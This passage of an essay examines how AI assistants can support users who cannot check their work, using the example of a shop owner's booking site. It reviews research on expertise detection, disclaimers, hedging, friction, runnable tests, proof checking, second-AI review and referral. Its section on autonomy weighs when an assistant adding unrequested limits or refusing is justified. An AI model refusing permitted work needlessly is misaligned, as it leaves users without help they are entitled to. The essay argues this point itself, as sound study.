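| Second example | 50 | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% |
| Personal requests | 40 | 32 | 96 | 8 | 25% |

The figures of 180 and 40 sessions rest on Claude's estimates and could easily be too high or too low. Anthropic describes its measures as directionally accurate, not exact, and whether people could do a task themselves is an imperfect guide to whether they can check it. Still, the table suggests that the same detector could be useful in a coding tool and a nuisance in a general chatbot.

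A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth giving. In the second example, the warnings are worthwhile if a correct one does more than 2.4 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. That is plausible if a wrong warning takes ten seconds to read and a correct one prevents a leak. But wrong warnings do more harm if they are so frequent that users stop reading any warnings.

Warnings would be more reliable if the assistant looked at the task first and ran the detector only where errors would be costly and stay hidden. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 sessions meet this condition, including 45 of the 50 sessions in which the user cannot check the work. The detector would then give 36 right warnings and about 21 wrong ones. It would miss 14 of the 50 sessions instead of 10, but the share of warnings that are right would rise from 30 to about 64 per cent.

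All of these examples assume a detector that catches 80 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent. Judging by *RecQuest*'s results, a detector working only from the user's conversation may do much worse.

### Objections to profiling users

Experts often write casually. One of Park and colleagues' participants, a self-described expert, asked the chatbot to "tell me everything that you know" about two methods of scheduling computer tasks. The text-only version of their system rated this person a novice because the broad request looked like a beginner's. Mistaking a novice for an expert is more dangerous. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) notes that anyone can paste a question full of jargon from the web. A shop owner who copies a professional specification would look like an expert and might get no warning about the access rules.

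A detector could also mistake poor English for poor knowledge. In the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, the model that could not infer education could detect English proficiency. It scored 70.4, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 58.9. Some proposed signs of expertise could make this mistake more likely. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) considers jargon and readability, citing research in which people associated longer words with more expertise. A database engineer writing in her third language, or in a dialect less common in the model's training data, may use short words even though she knows exactly what she wants.

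An acceptable average can hide such a bias. In the first example, the detector wrongly warned 80 of the 800 people who could check their work. Suppose 200 of those 800 were writing in a second language, and the detector wrongly flagged 25 per cent of them but only 5 per cent of the other 600. The first group would get 50 wrong warnings and the second 30, for the same total of 80. To find the bias, a developer would have to measure the rate of wrong warnings separately for equally knowledgeable people in each group.

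Privacy is a further problem, especially for methods that need a history of the user. Typing patterns can help identify a person, and Park and colleagues warn that these patterns also vary with fatigue, unfamiliar keyboards and motor impairments. They suggest keeping the data on the user's own device. An assistant could base its estimate only on the current task and then discard the estimate, which would reveal less about the user but be less accurate.

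People may feel patronised when an assistant underestimates what they know. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to rate expertise in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. In 4 per cent of them, Copilot's replies seemed to be written for someone who knew less than the user's messages suggested, and these users appeared less satisfied. In 57 per cent, the replies seemed to be written for someone who knew more.

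The link with satisfaction was weak, explaining about 3 per cent of the variation, and a model estimated both satisfaction and expertise. The study also covered the level of Copilot's answers, not warnings, which might annoy people more or less than an answer that is too simple. Still, Copilot appears to have overestimated its users' expertise far more often than it underestimated it, and overestimation is the greater risk for someone who cannot check the work.

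### Asking the user

An assistant could avoid much of this guesswork by asking, "How would you know if this were wrong?"

Cao and Huang's results suggest that an assistant can judge a user's expertise much better if it asks questions first. Existing methods that did not question the user identified the user's level on a five-level scale 16 to 22 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. After asking an average of 1.2 questions, their system correctly identified human participants' levels 56 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. But the researchers had assigned each participant a level and a list of concepts to know, and real users may be harder to place than people playing a role.

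Their system asked about knowledge and reasoning to pitch an answer at the right level. An assistant could also use this idea to ask how the user would detect an error, but that use is untested. Unlike rating her own expertise, answering this question requires her to name a check, which the assistant can compare with the ways the work could fail.

The shop owner would probably say she would make a test booking. That is a good check of the calendar, but the assistant can tell from her answer that she has no check for the access rules. A programmer might write "query the table logged out" in lower case with no full stop, and her casual style would not count against her. Neither would have to reveal her education or job, or let the assistant record her typing.

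The question takes time to answer, and people asked it in every session would soon type anything to get past it. An assistant could ask it only when errors would be serious and go unnoticed, which in the earlier example would mean asking in 250 sessions instead of 1,000. Some users will answer that they would ask the assistant, as one of the lawyers in Mata did, and that answer is also informative.

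The method still depends on the assistant recognising possible failures. If the assistant has overlooked that strangers can query the database directly, it may accept the test booking as a sufficient check of the whole site.

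## Warnings, built-in checks and referral to experts

The shop owner's answer that she would make a test booking shows that she would miss a fault in the access rules. The assistant could then warn her, make her stop and think, give her a better test, have a second AI review the code, or tell her whom to hire. Researchers have mostly tried these measures on people answering factual questions, who can look something up when they become suspicious, but the shop owner can't look up whether her own site leaks data.

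### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is a general statement of an assistant's limits, such as "I am not a doctor". It takes almost no effort to add and a second to read. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, searched for disclaimers in 17 language models' answers to 500 medical questions. They ran all the tests in early 2025 and grouped the models by year of release.

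| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (one model) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

For questions about medical images, the reported share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 per cent for 2023 models to 1.05 per cent for 2025 models. The 2025 figure looks too low. The reported results for the four individual 2025 models average about 10 per cent, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still attached a disclaimer to 69 per cent of its answers about chest X-rays.

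Sharma and her co-authors counted only statements about the model itself, not advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted both. In July 2025 they sent each of four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 replies, 97 per cent indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and the advice was more urgent for more serious symptoms. Models of that period seem to have rarely mentioned their own limits but nearly always recommended a doctor.

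Other counts of disclaimers vary widely. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9 per cent of its replies about hip X-rays. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and other models, found disclaimers in 82.8 per cent of text answers about back pain but only 28 per cent of answers about images. The rate evidently depends on the question and on what the researchers count.

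The decline may matter less than it seems, because a notice attached to good and bad answers alike gives no reason to doubt any particular one. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the models on eye emergencies and found that DeepSeek R1's disclaimers had almost no relation to how often its answers were potentially harmful. A general warning also failed to protect the BCG consultants, who chose the wrong brand shortly after hearing one.

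### "I'm not sure, but"

An assistant can instead express doubt about a particular answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some had no AI. The rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", placed at random on right and wrong answers alike.

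| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI that sometimes hedged, but not on this answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| AI that hedged on this answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |

Across all questions, people were right 63.9 per cent of the time with the AI that never hedged and 72.8 per cent with the one that sometimes did. People without AI did about as well as the second group, at 74.2 per cent, but this is partly because the AI was often wrong. At the rates in the table, even the AI that never hedged would have raised people's accuracy if it had been right more than about 75 per cent of the time.

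The hedges gave participants a reason to look further, and they were able to search the web. They reported relying on their own web search for 34 per cent of the hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others.

A model also has to express doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), three quarters of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged answers 40 per cent of the time, so a user who trusted every unhedged answer would often have been wrong.

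Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, show that the effect of hedges depends heavily on where they are placed. In their puzzle, a person tells an AI which patterned pieces to place but cannot see the AI's board, much as the shop owner cannot see her agent's code. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78 per cent of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and hedged the moves they knew to be wrong, people accepted only 36 per cent of the wrong moves and still accepted 74 per cent of the right ones. But hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, which barely distinguished right from wrong moves, could do more harm than good.

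Labels and scores have done little better. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. People rated the accuracy of answers labelled "high confidence" at 3.77 out of 5 and those labelled "low confidence" at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers also differed by about 0.15 points, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect. One interviewee took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and said she would therefore not need to check the answer herself.

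People can use more detailed displays of uncertainty as a substitute for checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions with answers from an AI that was right half the time. People saw either no uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words. With each type of display, and with none, between 62 and 66 per cent of their final answers were correct. When people saw scores for each step, the share of questions on which they opened the linked sources fell from 56 to 32 per cent. The shading increased agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 per cent.

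### Why "I may be wrong" is not enough

A warning is useful if it leads to a better decision, which requires the user to have a better option. Suppose the booking site is worth $2,000 to the shop owner and a fault in the access rules would cost $4,000. Publishing makes sense as long as she puts the chance of a fault below 50 per cent. A warning that raises her estimate from 5 to 30 per cent makes her more anxious but doesn't change her decision to publish.

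Suppose the assistant also gives her a test that nine in ten leaky sites would fail, and can repair any fault it finds. If the chance of a fault is 30 per cent, the expected loss drops from $1,200 to $120.

*U-Lens* (2026) similarly argues that even if an assistant marks what it is unsure of in a long answer, users still have to decide which of the marked parts deserve attention and what to do about them in limited time. An outsider is badly placed to make either decision. If the assistant lists nine uncertain points about the shop owner's site, from the font licence to the access rules, she needs a web developer to work out which ones matter.

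### Making people stop and think

Another approach is to add friction by making users do something before they can accept the AI's result. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes them as withholding information or having people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested several in 2021 and found that they reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that people disliked them, and that the most effective versions were often the most frustrating.

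Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of friction all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need such friction most.

Ghosh and colleagues tested friction in an experiment where 214 people reviewed a language model's plan and draft for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

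The group that identified assumptions overlooked the fewest errors. It overlooked significantly fewer than the "what if" group, but its advantage over the group with no friction could have been due to chance. Users found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a developer who chose between the two by asking users would probably have picked the less effective one.

Built-in checks also take up users' time. In a typical Claude Code session, the agent takes about 40 actions. A 30-second question before each would add 20 minutes, and most people would soon click through without reading. A single question before the site goes public would add only 30 seconds. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise suggest slowing users down at critical decision points.

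Friction, such as having to answer a question before seeing the AI's answer, makes people use knowledge they already have. A law student who writes down her own answer first may notice that the AI's differs. The shop owner can't make that comparison if the assistant asks her to choose database permissions first, because she doesn't know enough to choose them.

But she could answer a question about her own business. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, a language model wrote out the assumptions behind each step, and people only had to judge them. An agent could similarly tell her, "This plan assumes that customers may see each other's names. Is that what you want?" Her answer would expose the fault. Nobody has tested whether such questions help outsiders find errors in software.

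### Tests an outsider can run

There is better evidence for making the work easier to check than for making people try harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people in total and found, according to *AI Watchdog*, that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

People can often check an AI's work from a precise description in plain language. In the puzzle experiment, part of the improvement came from telling people exactly which piece the AI had placed. A shop owner with no training can see that "anyone who opens your site can read every booking" is unacceptable, but can't judge "I configured row-level security." The agent must base its description on the actual rules, because a description of what it meant to write will sound fine even if the rules don't work.

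A plain-language test gives the user an action, the result she should see and the result that would mean trouble. For example, she could log in as one customer and try to open another's booking, which the site should refuse. The agent can show her that the test detects the fault, so she doesn't have to take this on trust. It makes a copy of the site with invented customers, removes the access rule from the copy and shows her that the copy fails the test. Programmers call this mutation testing, and it guards against tests that pass whatever the code does.

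To check calculations, the user can try cases whose answers she already knows. If the assistant builds a spreadsheet for sales tax, she can enter invoices that her accountant has already processed. If the spreadsheet gets a random 5 per cent of invoices wrong, ten known invoices have only a 40 per cent chance of revealing it, and she would need about 60 for a 95 per cent chance. A few awkward cases, such as a refund or a sale abroad, may reveal more than dozens of ordinary ones. The assistant can suggest which kinds to include.

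### Sources that people can open

For factual claims, a source serves as the test. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people trust answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong. Clickable sources, however, made people more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

That benefit depends on people opening the links. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that the trust references inspire typically declines once somebody checks them and finds them wrong. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people said they had based their answer on the linked sources for about two thirds of the questions, but they opened a link for only about one third. One participant explained assuming that the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched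 it.

Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted less work and preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim it supports. This saves readers from searching for the excerpt, but they still have to understand it.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has the strongest built-in check. The program Lean verifies a proof step by step, but only if the proof is written in Lean's formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms, whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof.

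In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimisation, counts as one of the two big open problems in her field. The conjecture held that on a flat-sided shape in many dimensions, the number of steps needed to get from any corner to any other along the edges is at most a fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. The disproof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so nobody needs to search it for a faulty step.

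Lean can check the proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended conjecture. An older version of the conjecture set the limit at the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, and Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010. If the formal statement had contained that limit by mistake, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of something mathematicians already knew. Checking the statement and its definitions is much less work than checking the proof, because they are usually far shorter, but it requires a reader who understands the conjecture.

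Proofs about software can have the same gap. Suppose an agent proves that no customer can read another customer's booking. The theorem could be true even if a visitor who is not logged in, and so does not count as a customer, can read every booking. Linkable's access rules failed in this way. The shop owner can help by saying what she wants in her own words, such as "nobody but me may see a phone number". Checking whether the formal statement matches that sentence takes someone who can read both.

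### A second AI as checker

If she has nobody to ask, she could ask another AI to check the code. Repeated AI audits caught nearly all the flaws on a practice site, but asking a coding agent to review its own changes achieved little.

The main limit is that the checker may make the same mistakes as the builder. Suppose that a share $s$ of faults lies in a blind spot common to all the models, and that each checker independently catches a share $c$ of the rest. After $k$ checks, the share of faults remaining is

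$$s + (1-s)(1-c)^k.$$

With $c$ at 90 per cent, 1,000 faulty sites would leave:

| Number of AI checks | Still faulty, no common blind spot | Still faulty, half the faults in a common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 550 |
| 2 | 10 | 505 |
| 3 | 1 | about 500 |

In the right-hand column, the second and third checks add almost nothing, although three approvals in a row would probably reassure the shop owner a great deal. The numbers are invented, and the real overlap surely varies by task.

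Several steps should reduce this problem. The checker can be a different company's model, and it can work from the shop owner's original request instead of the builder's summary, which may have left out a requirement. Best of all, it can attack the running site. If it requests the customer list from the database as a stranger and receives 300 phone numbers, the result doesn't depend on either model's assessment. This also helps with false alarms, because a successful attack is hard to dispute. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the site is safe, since a cleverer one might succeed.

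### Sending people to an expert

A good expert can find faults that neither the user nor the machines can, but only if the user goes to one. Telling the user to "consult a professional" is the weakest form of referral. In the study by Reis and colleagues, two raters judged that online advice would be enough at first for 77 of the 227 patients, yet three of the four models told most of those 77 to see a professional. A patient who gets the same advice for a rash and a racing heart may stop listening to it, although the models did sound more urgent about the dangerous cases. The study scored only the replies and did not test whether anyone would follow them.

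A more useful referral names the kind of expert and the question to ask, which can make the advice affordable. In the earlier example, the access rules had a 5 per cent chance of a fault that would cost $4,000. Suppose a general security test takes a day and costs $600, while an hour's work on the access rules alone costs $100 and finds nine in ten faults.

| Option | Price | Expected loss that remains | Total |
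|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| A day's general test, finding nearly everything | $600 | $10 | $610 |
| An hour on the access rules | $100 | $20 | $120 |

If the shop owner is told only to "have a professional look at it", she might ask for the first quotation, see $600 and reasonably decline. The hour is worth paying for, but she cannot request it unless somebody tells her that the access rules need testing.

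The right expert may also be cheaper than people expect. A pharmacist can answer many questions about doses without an appointment, and a tenants' advice service may read a lease for free. Referral may not help people who have no such service nearby.

An assistant can also decline part of a task, or redesign the task to remove the part the user cannot check. If the site sends no text reminders, it needs no phone numbers, and a leak would expose much less. The shop owner could also keep her own web page and link it to a ready-made booking service. Both options require her to give up something she wanted, so the choice should be hers.

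### Autonomy and protection

Published rules for AI models give reasons both to follow a person's instructions and to add protections she didn't ask for. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in October 2026. The spec's foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and its other values include honesty and transparency, human agency, and harm minimisation. Under the spec, a person's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what she values. The shop owner never told the agent to keep strangers out of her database, but she would certainly want it to, so being faithful to her intent means adding the access rule unasked.

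Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions "within their own purview". It allows people to rely on Claude for coding projects they could not do themselves, if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Its professional standards include honesty about what Claude did and did not do, and "doing careful work even if no one will check it". The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and only tests can show how closely the models follow it.

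There are strong reasons to leave the decision to the user. Many people turn to an assistant because they cannot afford a professional, and a refusal leaves them with no help or sends them to a less careful tool. An assistant will also misjudge some people, and a needless refusal does them more harm than a needless warning because they lose the whole job rather than a few seconds.

But the shop owner does not obviously have the right to make decisions about her customers' phone numbers. Her customers have not agreed to test her website, and she cannot consent for them.

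This suggests choosing a measure by how much it burdens her and whom it protects. Secure settings that take nothing away from her should be the default. When protection would require her to give up a feature or pay someone, the assistant should explain the choice and let her make it. Refusal makes sense when a fault would seriously harm other people, the harm could not be undone, and the user rejects every reasonable precaution. This would apply to a public site that stores patients' medical records and has no working access rules, but not to a hair salon's calendar, especially if a version that stores no phone numbers is available.

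### A reply to the shop owner

The reply below combines the best-supported measures. It names the one part that could fail unnoticed and gives her a test, a question for an expert and a way to avoid the problem. It leaves out the general disclaimer and the confidence score. Nobody has tested a reply like this as a whole. A trial could plant a leak in the site of each outsider in a group, give half of them the reply, and compare how many leaks reach the public in each half.

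> Your site takes bookings and sends reminders, but I haven't published it yet because the rules that stop strangers from reading your customers' names and phone numbers could fail without you noticing. I requested the customer list from the database twice, once as a visitor who wasn't logged in and once as a different customer, and got nothing either time. On a copy with invented customers and the rules removed, the same requests returned the full list, so this test can detect a leak. But I wrote both the rules and the test, and I could have overlooked the same thing in both. You can check part of this in five minutes by making a booking as "Anna", copying the web address of the confirmation page, and opening it in a private window, first without logging in and then logged in as "Ben". Finally, you can change the last digit of the address and reload. If you see anyone else's details at any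 point, the site shouldn't be published, and I'll need to know what you saw. A stranger could try things that this doesn't cover, so I suggest either of two options. You could publish today without text reminders, and the site would store a first name and a time for each booking, but no phone numbers. Or you could keep the reminders and first pay a web developer who knows Supabase for about an hour to answer this: "Using only what a visitor's browser receives, can you read or change anyone else's booking or phone number? Please try it both logged in and logged out." Which would you prefer, and should your staff see customers' phone numbers, or only you?
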